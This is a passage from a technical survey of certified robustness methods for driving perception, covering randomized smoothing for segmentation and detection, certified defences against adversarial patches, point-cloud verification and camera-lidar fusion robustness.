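Randomized smoothing covers every perturbation within an L2 radius, including the worst one an attacker could pick, unlike the sampling guarantees for YOLO detectors and segmentation networks. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, which takes a vote over predictions on many noisy copies of the image.

### From a majority vote to a radius

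The usual certificate comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019; a different Cohen from the author of VerifIoU). The method adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of an image x. Suppose the original classifier labels a share p of the noisy copies "stop sign", where p is more than one half. The certified radius is the distance an attacker can move x without "stop sign" losing its majority.

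Moving x by a vector δ of length r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The attacker gains most if the copies labelled "stop sign" are those the cloud moves away from. How much more or less likely a copy becomes depends only on its position along the direction of δ, so in the worst case a flat boundary perpendicular to δ separates "stop sign" from the other labels, with "stop sign" on the side the cloud moves away from. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, makes this argument exact.

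Along δ, the noise follows an ordinary one-dimensional normal distribution. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For the near side to have probability p, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, the centre of the cloud is closer to the boundary by r, and the share of "stop sign" answers falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This share stays above one half as long as r is less than

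R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.75, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.674 and R is 0.17. p alone cannot justify a larger radius, because a classifier with a flat decision boundary at distance R would have the same p and fail just beyond R.

For a real network, p must be estimated from samples. If all n noisy copies agree, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). Certifying a radius of 2σ then takes about 300 copies, 3σ takes about 5,100, and 4σ takes about 218,000. In practice, a larger radius requires more noise, and the network must still recognise the scene through noise that, at a σ of 0.25, has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels.

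### Certifying two million pixels together

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) extended the method to segmentation. Applying smoothing directly would give each pixel its own vote and radius, and the image the smallest of those radii, so a single pixel on the edge of a kerb that keeps switching between "road" and "pavement" would leave the whole image without a certificate.

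The SegCertify algorithm fixes a threshold τ in advance. It labels a pixel only if the pixel's most common class has a probability above τ, and otherwise abstains. Every labelled pixel has the same radius, R = σΦ⁻¹(τ), so τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 again give 0.17. No single perturbation within that radius can change the majority class of any labelled pixel.

SegCertify picks a class for each pixel from 10 noisy copies of the image, then counts how often the network predicts that class on 100 new copies. If the true probability of that prediction is exactly 0.75, the network will predict the class on at least 89 of the 100 copies about 0.04% of the time. For one pixel, 89 is enough for 99.9% confidence that the probability exceeds 0.75. But a Cityscapes image has 2,097,152 pixels, and a 0.1% error rate for each could produce about 2,100 false certificates.

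The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. This leaves about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per pixel and raises the requirement from 89 agreeing copies to 98. Fischer's team mainly use the slightly more lenient Holm correction, which ranks the pixels from strongest evidence to weakest and relaxes the limit after each one that passes. Once about 77% of the pixels have passed, 97 agreeing copies are enough. With either correction, the chance of any false certificate in the image is at most 0.1%.

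Higher thresholds require more samples. At τ = 0.95, a pixel needs at least 419 samples to pass, even if they all agree. The experiments use 500.

According to the printed theorem, the thresholded model gives the same output for every perturbation within R, but the proof supports only the slightly weaker claim that the majority label stays the same. An attacker might still lower that label's probability at a pixel from 0.76 to 0.53, which would make the model abstain. To rule out abstention at a radius of 0.17, the original probability would have to be at least 0.91.

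### SegCertify on Cityscapes

Fischer and colleagues trained the segmentation network HRNetV2 on noisy images and tested it on 100 Cityscapes scenes. Some versions shrink the image before running the network and enlarge the result.

| Model and scale | Noise σ | Certified radius | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU | Abstained | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, full size | – | – | 97% | 0.81 | – | 0.5 s |
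| Noise-trained network, full size | – | – | 91% | 0.57 | – | 0.5 s |
| SegCertify, full size | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 0.59 | 11% | 93 s |
| SegCertify, full size | 0.50 | 0.34 | 34% | 0.06 | 40% | 92 s |
| SegCertify, half size | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 0.54 | 6% | 76 s |
| SegCertify, half size | 0.50 | 0.34 | 86% | 0.54 | 10% | 76 s |
| SegCertify, quarter size, τ = 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 83% | 0.42 | 11% | 229 s |
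| SegCertify, quarter size, τ = 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 77% | 0.38 | 20% | 230 s |

SegCertify's accuracy is certified, meaning it counts only pixels that are labelled correctly and keep that label throughout the radius. The model abstains mostly at boundaries between classes, and often on pixels that the network would have mislabelled anyway.

Most of the lost quality comes from training on noise. On full-size images, that training alone reduces the mean IoU from 0.81 to 0.57, while the vote barely changes it. Pixel accuracy understates this loss because roads, buildings and sky fill most of a street scene. Shrinking the image averages out some of the noise, so accuracy at σ = 0.50 rises from 34% at full size to 86% at half size.

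SegCertify takes about 180 times as long as the ordinary network. It spends around 30 seconds on statistical tests, which the team did not optimise, and nearly all the rest of the time running the network. A total L2 change of 0.17 is very small for an image with 6.3 million colour values.

### Coarser labels instead of abstention

A pixel often fails the test because the network switches between related classes, such as "car" and "truck". *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2024) certifies such pixels under a broader label, such as "vehicle". Its algorithm, AdaptiveCertify, uses the first batch of noisy copies to measure the gap between each pixel's two highest average scores. The smaller the gap, the coarser the label it tries. It then runs SegCertify's test on new copies, counting "car" and "truck" as the same answer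 if the label is "vehicle".

Coarse labels are easier to certify, but labelling every pixel "object" would be useless, so the team also measure how much information the labels carry. With 19 classes, a correct certified label that covers k of them scores 1 − ln k/ln 19, so an exact class scores 1 and a group of two scores 0.76.

On 100 Cityscapes images, AdaptiveCertify reduced abstentions from 7.3% to 5.2% of pixels, and from 19.3% to 13.7% along object boundaries. On ACDC, which has street scenes in bad weather and at night, abstentions fell from 21.8% to 16.4%. The information score rose by only 0.01 on each dataset, so the gain is modest at this noise level. The gain is larger at a radius of 0.82, where abstentions on 200 Cityscapes images fell from 39% to 28%. A certified coarse label such as "vehicle" is often nearly as useful for path planning as a more specific one such as "truck".

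*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies SegCertify's threshold to attribution maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a prediction.

### Medians for bounding boxes

Box coordinates are numbers, so they cannot be smoothed by majority vote over noisy copies of the image. They can be averaged, but the resulting bounds are loose. Suppose a coordinate can range from 0 to 640 pixels and averages 320 over the noisy copies. For a shift of r = σ, the standard bound guarantees only that the new average lies between 102 and 538, even if every copy gave almost exactly 320.

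*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) replaced the average with the median. Let q be the 84th percentile of the noisy outputs. Whether an output is at most q is a yes-or-no question, so the formula for classifiers applies with p = 0.84. Because Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, after an input shift of length σ at least Φ(1 − 1) = 0.5 of the new outputs are still at most q, and so is their median. The same argument from below shows that the new median is at least the 16th percentile of the original outputs. For a general shift of length r, the two limits are the percentiles Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) of the original outputs. These limits are close together if the noisy outputs are close together.

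The experiments use r = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, which give the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. Chiang's team estimate these percentiles from 2,000 noisy copies. For 99.999% confidence, they have to use more extreme values, roughly the 100th and 1,900th in sorted order.

A detector also returns a different number of boxes for each noisy copy, and their order can change. If a car comes first in one list and third in another, the median of the first entries mixes different objects. Chiang and colleagues therefore sort the boxes into bins by class and by position in a 3 × 3 grid, then order each bin by the boxes' centres. They fill missing places with infinity and take the median and the two limits separately for every coordinate and class label. A certificate requires the label to stay the same and the IoU to exceed 0.5 for the worst of 16 extreme boxes, a check that VerifIoU later used.

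The infinite values make the certificate sensitive to missed detections. If a car is alone in its bin and the detector misses it in 10% of the copies, the upper limit is infinite, so the car is not certified. An extra box at the front of a bin in 10% of the copies can have the same effect, because it pushes the other boxes back one place.

The team also denoise each copy with a separate network before detection, so the detector needs no retraining. They tested three detectors on 5,000 COCO photographs. Average precision summarises precision across recall levels, and certified average precision is a lower bound on that score under attack.

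| Detector | Type | Original average precision | After smoothing | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | One-stage | 48.7% | 31.9% | 4.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | Two-stage | 51.3% | 30.5% | 1.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | Two-stage | 50.5% | 29.9% | 1.5% |

Sorting and binning made a large difference. With YOLOv3, sorting the boxes by confidence without binning them gave a certified precision of 1.2%. Using the best sorting and binning but no noise removal gave 0.4%.

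These certificates are probably far too pessimistic. An attack on the most robust smoothed detector reduced its recall by only 1.1%, although the attack used just 20 steps and estimated the gradient from five noisy samples. Even so, a smoothed detector is of no practical use for driving if it loses a third of its precision without any attack and guarantees only 4% under attack.

### Detection under adversarial patches

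An L2 certificate offers no protection against a printed sticker. A patch that covers 1% of a 640 × 640 image can change 12,288 colour values by any amount, which gives an L2 distance of up to 111. Certificates against patches instead cover any patch contents up to a fixed area. Like smoothing, they combine predictions from many altered copies of the image, but the copies have masked regions instead of random noise.

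*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) defends against patches that make objects disappear. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and makes two copies for each line, each with one side masked. The detector runs on these 120 copies as well as the original. If a line does not cross the patch, one of its two copies hides the patch completely. The patch cannot affect the detector's output on that copy, and the detector may still recognise the visible part of the object.

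ObjectSeeker then has to remove duplicate boxes without letting the attacker delete the good one. It discards a box from a masked copy only if more than 60% of that box lies inside a box of the same class from the original image. If the good box covers half of a pedestrian and nothing else, any box from the original image that replaces it must cover more than 0.6 × 50% = 30% of the pedestrian. ObjectSeeker merges the remaining boxes with similar ones, which can only increase how much of the object they cover.

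Xiang et al. certify an object by repeating this reasoning for every possible position of the patch. The certificate involves no random sampling, so it is as certain as a proof, but it covers only the defended system, not the original detector. The table gives the share of labelled objects certified against one square patch covering 1% of the image. YOLOR is a one-stage detector, Swin is the backbone of a two-stage Mask R-CNN, and KITTI is a dataset of driving images.

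| Dataset and detector | Average precision, before → after | Patch far from object | Patch close to object | Patch on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC photographs, YOLOR | 94.3% → 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO photographs, YOLOR | 70.3% → 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| KITTI, YOLOR | 93.2% → 92.9% | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |
| KITTI, Swin | 89.5% → 89.4% | 68.8% | 43.7% | 10.5% |

The last column matters most for road safety, because an attacker can put a sticker on a vehicle or wear a printed shirt. Part of the difficulty is unavoidable, because a square patch covering 1% of a KITTI image (roughly 1,240 × 375 pixels) is about 68 pixels wide and can hide a distant car completely.

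The certificates also require only that the reported box overlap some part of the object and have the right class. This is why 82.3% of the KITTI objects can pass even though the confidence threshold is set to find 80% of them by the usual standard of an IoU above 0.5. For patches far from the object, a variant certifies an IoU above 0.5 for 48.3% of VOC objects with YOLOR. The guarantee does not cover false boxes that a patch might create.

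ObjectSeeker loses almost no accuracy and runs at close to real time, processing 25 frames per second with 10 lines in each direction, 640-pixel images and eight graphics cards. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) criticises certified defences for depending on a preset size and number of patches. ObjectSeeker does not need the patch's size to run, but each certificate assumes one. Two patches require combinations of masks. When each patch was 0.5%, the certified share for patches on the object fell to 5.1% on 200 VOC images.

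### Segmentation under adversarial patches

*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022), from the automotive supplier Bosch, introduces a similar method called demasked smoothing. Segmentation needs a label for every pixel, including the masked ones, so a second network fills in the masked areas with plausible content before segmentation.

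In recovery mode, the method divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes five copies, each showing every fifth column. The patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it affects at most two copies. If the network gives a pixel the same label in all five copies, it will still give that label in at least three under attack, so the majority label stays the same. The certificate also applies to a frame that may already contain one patch, because it covers every one-patch change to the frame, including the one that restores the clean image.

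Detection mode keeps the original network's output and only raises an alarm. It makes copies of the image, each with a strip masked at a different position, so that at least one copy hides the patch completely. It then compares the prediction for each copy with the prediction for the unmasked image. If a patch changes the label of a certified pixel, the predictions disagree and trigger the alarm for that pixel.

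The experiments used general scenes from ADE20K and COCO-Stuff. With BEiT-B, a transformer network, detection mode certified the correct label for 63.6% of ADE20K pixels against a 1% patch, but it also raised false alarms on 20% of correctly labelled pixels in clean images. Recovery mode certified 46.2% against a 0.5% patch, but the mean IoU on clean images fell from 0.53 to 0.25 because each copy shows only a fifth of the scene.

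Results for small objects are much worse than those percentages indicate. In recovery mode, the certified share of correct pixels averaged 41% over classes that usually fill much of the image, such as road and sky, but only 13% over all classes. Processing the 2,000 ADE20K images on five graphics cards took 1.2 hours in recovery mode and 2 hours in detection mode, equivalent to about 11 and 18 seconds per image on one card.

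### What smoothing costs and how much newer methods save

Like the other sampling methods, smoothing scales because it needs only the network's outputs. It can also be adapted to fused camera and lidar data. But the guarantee is useful only if the vehicle runs the smoothed model.

Voting in the vehicle takes too much computation. SegCertify needs 110 runs per frame in its least demanding setting, and median smoothing needs 2,000. Voting on fewer copies would reduce the computation but lead to more abstentions or mistakes. *LipSSD* also describes median smoothing as hard to deploy where detection has to be fast.

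Several recent methods reduce the number of runs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling by calculating how noise passes through a locally linear approximation of the network. It makes certification nearly ten times as fast on two image-classification datasets and does not need training on noisy images. If the same saving carried over to SegCertify, a full-size street scene would still take about 9 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) uses a surrogate model to estimate the radius, avoiding the per-image sampling that took about 110 seconds in the experiments of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. An estimated radius is a guarantee only if the surrogate's errors have a proven limit.

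Other work aims for larger radii or less loss of accuracy. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives larger radii by adding a limit on how quickly the network's output can change and using tighter confidence intervals. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the noise level vary between images. This could help because heavy noise hurts accuracy on difficult images, while light noise limits the radius on easy ones.

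*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) may offer the most practical proposal for driving. It calibrates a low-compute substitute against the full certificate, which it keeps as a fallback. The method can be combined with early stopping, which ends sampling once the evidence is sufficient. The drawback is that the guarantee holds on average over images, not for each one. With an error rate of 0.1%, a camera recording 30 frames per second would produce about 108 wrong certificates an hour, and they could all fall in the same kind of difficult scene.

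## Certificates for lidar point clouds and camera-lidar fusion

The certificates described so far are for images, where every value has a fixed place on a grid. The points in a lidar scan have no meaningful order, and their number changes from scan to scan, partly because some surfaces reflect too little light for the sensor to register.

Some perturbation sets for point clouds move all the points together, for example by rotating an object by any angle up to 10 degrees. This gives an effective input dimension of 1, or 3 if the object can turn about any axis. Other sets let each point shift independently, which gives 3,072 free values for 1,024 points. An attacker may also add, delete or replace points. A new point can appear anywhere, so certificates against these changes limit the number of points changed rather than the distance they move.

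### PointNet and global max pooling

Many later point-cloud networks build on PointNet, a simple classifier. In *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*, Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) verified a version in which five layers turn each point's three coordinates into 1,024 features, using the same weights for every point. Global max pooling then keeps the largest value of each feature across all the points, and three more layers turn these 1,024 values into class scores.

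The largest value of each feature does not depend on the order of the points, and the network can pool any number of them. Deleting a point that supplies none of the 1,024 maxima leaves the pooled features unchanged, but adding a single point can in principle raise all 1,024 at once.

The verifier's bounds also become much looser at the pooling step. PointNet pools one value from every point at once, whereas an image network typically pools four values at a time.

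### How 3DCertify bounds a rotation

3DCertify, the verifier built by Lorenz's team, first turns the rotation into linear bounds. Rotating a point by an angle θ about the vertical axis changes its first coordinate from x to x cos θ − y sin θ. 3DCertify replaces this with the line x − yθ and bounds the error by interval arithmetic. For a point with x = y = 1 and any angle within ±90°, the error bound runs from −2.47 to 1.23, which is too wide to be useful. Within ±1°, the error is at most about 0.00016. 3DCertify therefore cuts the range into pieces 2° wide and verifies each one separately. A range of ±60° about one axis takes 60 pieces, and ±5° about all three axes takes 5³ = 125.

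The second improvement is a tighter bound for max pooling. Suppose one value lies between −1 and 0.25, and another, x₂, lies between 0 and 1. DeepPoly, an earlier verifier, bounds their maximum from above by the constant 1. 3DCertify uses the line 0.25 + 0.75x₂, which falls to 0.25 when x₂ is 0. This bound also still depends on the input, so terms that depend on the same point can cancel in later layers.

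The time to find such a line grows exponentially with the number of values, so 3DCertify pools the values in small groups and then pools the results. For objects with 64 points, it took an average of 76 seconds with groups of eight and 56 seconds with groups of four, and it certified the same number of objects with both.

The classification experiments used ModelNet40, which contains single objects such as tables and aeroplanes but no road scenes. The table gives the share of correctly classified objects that 3DCertify proved robust when each object had 64 points.

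| Rotation | Range | Plain intervals | 3DCertify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical axis | ±20° | 70.7% | 96.7% |
| Vertical axis | ±60° | 54.3% | 95.7% |
| Two axes | ±5° | 6.5% | 89.1% |
| Two axes | ±10° | 3.3% | 73.9% |
| Three axes | ±2° | 1.1% | 69.6% |
| Three axes | ±5° | 0% | 58.7% |

The high figures for the vertical axis are partly due to the data preparation, which rotates every object by a random angle about that axis. Tilting is harder for the network itself. Lorenz and colleagues cite an attack on point-cloud classifiers that succeeded 95% of the time with three-axis rotations of at most 2.81°, so no verifier could have proved much more for those networks.

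The number of points matters more for driving. These results are for ±3° about the vertical axis, without cutting the range into pieces:

| Points per object | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly's pooling bound | 95.1% | 91.3% | 51.1% | 28.1% |
| 3DCertify's pooling bound | 97.5% | 93.5% | 66.7% | 37.1% |

A full lidar scan has around 100,000 points. Lorenz's team took a tenth of a second to compute the linear bounds for rotating a cloud of 300,000 points, but this is only the input step. They did not pass a cloud of that size through a network.

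Training can offset much of the loss. When each of 64 points could shift independently by 0.01, about 1% of the object's size, 3DCertify could not certify any objects for an ordinarily trained network. Training with interval bounds raised the certified share to 91.4% but lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 77.6%. For objects with 2,048 points, the same training gave a certified share of 94.9%. Networks trained this way had higher accuracy and a higher certified share with max pooling than with average pooling. In YOLOv3-tiny, by contrast, average pooling made verification much easier.

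The team also left out PointNet's T-Nets, small subnetworks that align the point cloud before classification and improve accuracy. Verifiers based on linear bounds could not handle them efficiently.

### Smoothing and voting on point clouds

Randomized smoothing can add noise to an object's rotation angle rather than to its individual points. *TPC* (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) classifies an object at many random angles and takes the most likely class. Rotations about a fixed axis add up, so the usual smoothing theorem applies directly to the angle. If the angles have a standard deviation of 10° and "car" has a probability of 98%, the certificate covers any rotation up to about 20.5°. The network classifies only rotated objects, which are much easier to recognise than images with heavy pixel noise.

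Other transformations are harder to certify. Rotations about different axes combine into another rotation, but their angles do not add. Tapering, which makes an object narrower towards one end, is harder still because two taperings in a row are not equivalent to a single tapering. For tapering, TPC adds noise to the points and certifies a grid of tapering strengths, spaced closely enough that the certificates also cover the strengths in between. The number of grid steps grows with the square root of the number of points, so a cloud with 100 times as many points needs ten times as many steps.

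TPC certified 69.2% of objects for rotations of up to 10° about any axis. For twisting by up to 20°, it certified 83.8%, compared with 20.3% for the method of Lorenz's team. The 83.8% applies to a smoothed classifier and holds with 99.9% confidence, while the 20.3% is proven for the original network. Chu and colleagues mainly study classifiers that give one label to a whole cloud, so their results do not show that a detector would find a car in a street scan.

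Neither method covers added or deleted points. PointGuard gives probabilistic certificates for changes to a few points by classifying many random subsets of the cloud and taking a vote. PointCert removes the randomness by using each point's coordinates to assign it to one of a fixed number of groups, so an added point can change only one group's vote. If 250 of 400 groups are classified as "car" and 150 as "van", 49 added points cannot change the result. PointGuard and PointCert both classify single objects, and every subset or group must contain enough points to be recognisable.

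### What voxel detectors add

Many lidar detectors for driving, including SECOND, divide the space around the vehicle into small cells called voxels. Most voxels are empty, so the detectors compute features for the ones that contain points and apply convolutions only where there is data. This sparse convolution saves a great deal of computation.

It is awkward to bound layer by layer because a tiny movement can change which cells are occupied. Turning the sensor by 0.1° moves a point 40 m away by 7 cm, which takes it out of a cell 5 cm wide. The old cell may become empty and a new one occupied, so the output can jump. A verifier would have to allow for both states of every such cell, and the set of convolutions to perform would depend on those states.

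Smoothing avoids the problem because it needs only the detector's outputs. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) used it in *COMMIT* to certify SECOND and a fusion detector that also uses sparse convolution.

### COMMIT: certifying a car that turns or moves

COMMIT checks whether a detector still finds the car in front when that car turns by up to 30° either way, or when its distance varies between 10 and 15 m. Each change has one parameter but affects thousands of pixels and lidar points at once.

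The method checks a grid of positions, spaced 0.1° or 0.01 m apart. At each position, it runs the detector on 1,000 copies of the image and the point cloud with Gaussian noise added to both, and takes the median confidence and the median of each box coordinate. Between grid positions, let M₁ be the largest L2 change in the image and M₂ the largest in the point cloud, and let σ₁ and σ₂ be the noise levels. The certificate depends on

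√(M₁²/σ₁² + M₂²/σ₂²).

If both changes are 0.1 and both noise levels are 0.25, this is 0.57. The median confidence between grid positions is then at least the 29th percentile of the confidences at a neighbouring position. Separate noise levels are useful because pixel values and coordinates have different scales.

To certify overlap, COMMIT has to bound seven numbers per box: three for position, three for size and one for heading. It encloses every possible footprint of the box in one polygon and counts any area outside the true footprint as lost overlap. This is sound but pessimistic, because no single box can stick out on all sides at once.

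The guarantee assumes, without proof, that no two images or point clouds taken between two neighbouring grid positions differ by more than the pair taken at those two positions. Huang and colleagues say this is hard to prove and test it on random examples. Their plots cover only images, and for rotation they use intervals of 0.06°, narrower than the 0.1° intervals in the certificates.

The scenes come from CARLA, a driving simulator. There are 62 for each type of change, all in one virtual town, and the images measure only 64 × 87 pixels. The four detectors are:

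- MonoCon, which uses only the camera.
- SECOND, which uses only lidar.
- CLOCs, which runs separate camera and lidar detectors and combines their candidate boxes.
- FocalsConv, which combines image and lidar features inside the network.

All four found every car in the unaltered scenes. The table gives the share of scenes certified with 95% confidence. In cells with two values, the first is for rotations up to ±20° and the second is for rotations up to ±30°.

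| Detector | Rotation, confidence ≥ 0.5 | Rotation, confidence ≥ 0.8 | Rotation, IoU ≥ 0.5 | Distance, confidence ≥ 0.5 | Distance, confidence ≥ 0.8 | Distance, IoU ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 95% / 92% | 76% / 76% | 0% / 0% | 48% | 27% | 0% |
| SECOND | 100% / 63% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | 68% / 68% | 50% / 50% | 69% / 53% | 100% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

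Huang's team concludes that current fusion models are more robust than single-sensor ones. The results for the fusion model CLOCs support this for changes in distance, where it leads on all three measures. The rotation results are mixed. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, the lidar-only SECOND is certified on no scenes, but at 0.5 it is certified on every scene up to ±20°, well ahead of CLOCs. SECOND also does better on overlap at ±20°, but that figure is uncertain because another table in the paper gives it 0% on 15 of the same scenes at only ±10°.

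FocalsConv always detects the turning car, but its predicted box does not stay accurate. This is a weakness of the model and not just a loose bound, because a search over angles up to ±15° found a box with an IoU below 0.5 in every scene.

In other cells, a certified rate of zero may only mean that the bound is loose. When the distance varied from 10 to 15 m, SECOND had no scenes certified for overlap, but a search for failures found none in at least 81% of scenes, about the same share as for CLOCs. The certified advantage of CLOCs in this case therefore comes at least partly from tighter bounds.

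Smoothing also changes the ranking. The same kind of search found no rotation up to ±20° that pushed the confidence of the ordinary CLOCs below 0.8, but it found one for the smoothed version in half the scenes. Certifying each rotation scene takes 600,000 runs of the detector.

### MMCert: a limit on changed pixels

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) certifies fusion models against an attacker who can change a limited number of elements in each sensor's data by any amount. Its road-segmentation experiment uses a colour image and a depth image from lidar. MMCert picks a small random subset of pixels from each image, runs the network on only those pixels, and repeats this many times. It then gives each pixel the label predicted most often across the runs.

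A changed pixel can affect only the subsets that contain it. Let e be the chance that a random pair of subsets contains no changed pixels. In the worst case, the attacker controls every other vote, so the winning label is safe if

p₁ − p₂ ≥ 2(1 − e),

where p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up. (The full theorem adds tiny rounding terms.) Suppose each image has 100,000 pixels and the network sees 1% of them. If an attacker changes ten pixels in each image, e is about 0.99²⁰ = 0.82. The winner then needs a lead of 36 percentage points.

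If the attacker changes 69 pixels in total in this example, e falls to just under one half, and even a unanimous vote gives no certificate. Showing the network only 0.1% of the pixels would raise this limit to about 690, but the network would then have to find the road from 100 pixels per image.

MMCert gave better guarantees than randomized ablation, an earlier single-input method that the team extended to both images. Sampling each sensor separately helps because the attacker has a separate limit for each. As in SegCertify, the Holm correction lets MMCert certify many pixels together. Both defences are for fusion models, so the comparison does not test whether a second sensor makes the vehicle safer.

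### Does fusion make detection safer?

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* that fusion does not guarantee robustness. They tested five camera-radar models on nuScenes, a dataset of real drives, corrupting one sensor at a time. The weakest setting of vertical motion blur lowered the mean average precision of the two object detectors, RADIANT and CRN, by 20% and 14%, and the strongest lowered both by 25%. One of the three depth-estimation models had five times its normal error.

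Radar corruption had much less effect. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered the detectors' precision by about 3%, and depth errors of 200% in the radar data lowered it by 4% and 8%. Zhou and colleagues explain that the models rely mainly on the dense camera features. These tests can't show that a detector makes good use of radar, because a network that ignored radar altogether would pass them all. The detectors commonly propose objects from the image first and keep only the radar points that match them. This filters out false radar points, but radar can then do little to help detect a pedestrian the camera has missed.

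The results do not contradict COMMIT's, because the two studies test different conditions. In COMMIT, the car actually turns and both sensors record it correctly, so neither has to make up for a fault in the other. In the camera-radar study, one sensor delivers bad data while the other works normally, which is when engineers expect redundancy to help.

COMMIT gives lower bounds for smoothed detectors over a continuous range of positions, subject to its assumption, whereas Zhou's team measured average performance at selected settings. The performance drops they measured prove that failures exist, but the small effect of radar corruption does not rule out a more effective radar attack. They also report no camera-only baseline for the same tests, so it is unclear from their figures whether adding radar helped or hurt.

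The earlier *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) does include single-sensor detectors. It simulates sensor faults on real driving data. The table gives mean average precision on nuScenes. Single-sensor detectors keep their normal score when the fault is in a sensor they do not use.

| Detector | Sensors | No fault | Only front camera works | Half of objects have no lidar points | No lidar |
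|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 56.8% | 56.8% | 28.4% | 0% |
| DETR3D | Cameras | 34.9% | 3.3% | 34.9% | 34.9% |
| PointAugmenting | Both | 46.9% | 31.6% | 21.3% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | Both | 61.0% | 17.5% | 34.0% | 0% |
| TransFusion | Both | 66.9% | 64.4% | 34.6% | 0% |

TransFusion is safer than lidar alone when cameras fail, but MVX-Net scores far below the lidar-only detector when only the front camera works. When the lidar fails completely, all three fusion models detect nothing, even though the cameras still work and a camera-only detector would score 34.9%.

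Fusion networks of both kinds are most vulnerable to faults in the sensor they depend on most, which is lidar in these models and the camera in the camera-radar models. Extra training on simulated faults raised MVX-Net's average score under camera faults from 44.3% to 49.1%, but slightly lowered its score under lidar faults.

The benchmark proposes, as a minimum standard, that a fusion model with one failed sensor should do no worse than a detector that uses only the other sensor. A vehicle could meet this standard for missed objects by running separate camera and lidar detectors and keeping every box that either one reports. If a certificate shows that the lidar detector cannot miss the car ahead, the combined system cannot miss it either, whatever happens to the camera. However, the system would also keep false boxes from both detectors, so a fault in either sensor could make the vehicle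 brake unnecessarily.

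## Lane estimation verified in part: the Audi network and the openpilot monitor

A lane estimator outputs only a few numbers, but its backbone is as hard to verify as a detector's. Two automotive studies therefore leave the backbone unverified. One proves a property of the last layers of a network developed by Audi. The other treats the lane network in openpilot, a driver-assistance system, as a black box and uses a monitor to check its lane lines against each camera frame.

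### A proof about the last layers

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues examined an Audi network that serves as a standby system. The network takes a camera image and outputs the next waypoint and orientation for the vehicle to follow.

The property is that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends to the right. It covers every image of a right-hand bend, not just small changes to one recorded image. "Far left" can be written as a set of linear inequalities on the waypoint, but a right-hand bend is as hard to define in pixels as Bollig's dogs. If all possible images are allowed, the verifier finds counterexamples that experts reject as irrelevant, such as images without any texture.

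The method cuts the network at a layer near the output. Let n be the values of the neurons in that layer, and let the head t be the remaining layers, which turn n into a waypoint. A second small network h, the characterizer, reads the same values and answers whether the road bends right. It learns this from images labelled by people and has to classify all of its training images correctly. The verifier then searches for an n that meets three conditions:

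n lies in S, h(n) = "yes", and t(n) is far to the left.

If no such n exists, the head cannot violate the property anywhere in the set S. The search excludes the pixels and the earlier layers. The remaining layers contain only ReLUs and batch normalisation, which is linear after training, so an exact solver can handle them.

How much the proof shows depends on the choice of S. Propagating bounds from the pixels would give a set that contains the neuron values for every possible image, but such a set can be too large to prove anything. Cheng and colleagues instead ran the training images through the network and recorded the smallest and largest value of each neuron. These ranges were often still too coarse, so in some cases they also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. For example, if two neurons each range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1, adding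 that limit removes 81% of the combinations that the separate ranges allow.

The images came from one section of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and from different lanes. Using the set derived from these images, the team proved the far-left property. They could not prove that the network never suggests going straight when the road bends right, and they suspect that the network itself is the reason. For conditions such as traffic in the adjacent lane, the characterizer did little better than chance, probably because layers near the output have already discarded information that does not affect the waypoint. The paper gives neither the network's size nor any run times.

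### What the proof assumes and what monitoring adds

The proof applies to the road only if the neuron values stay inside S and the characterizer recognises every right-hand bend.

The vehicle can check the first assumption while driving. It already computes the neuron values, so comparing them with the recorded limits takes little extra work. A value outside the limits triggers a warning, and may mean that the training data were incomplete or that the vehicle has left the conditions it was designed for. If all values are within the limits, the proof about the head applies to that frame, even if the image differs greatly from the training images.

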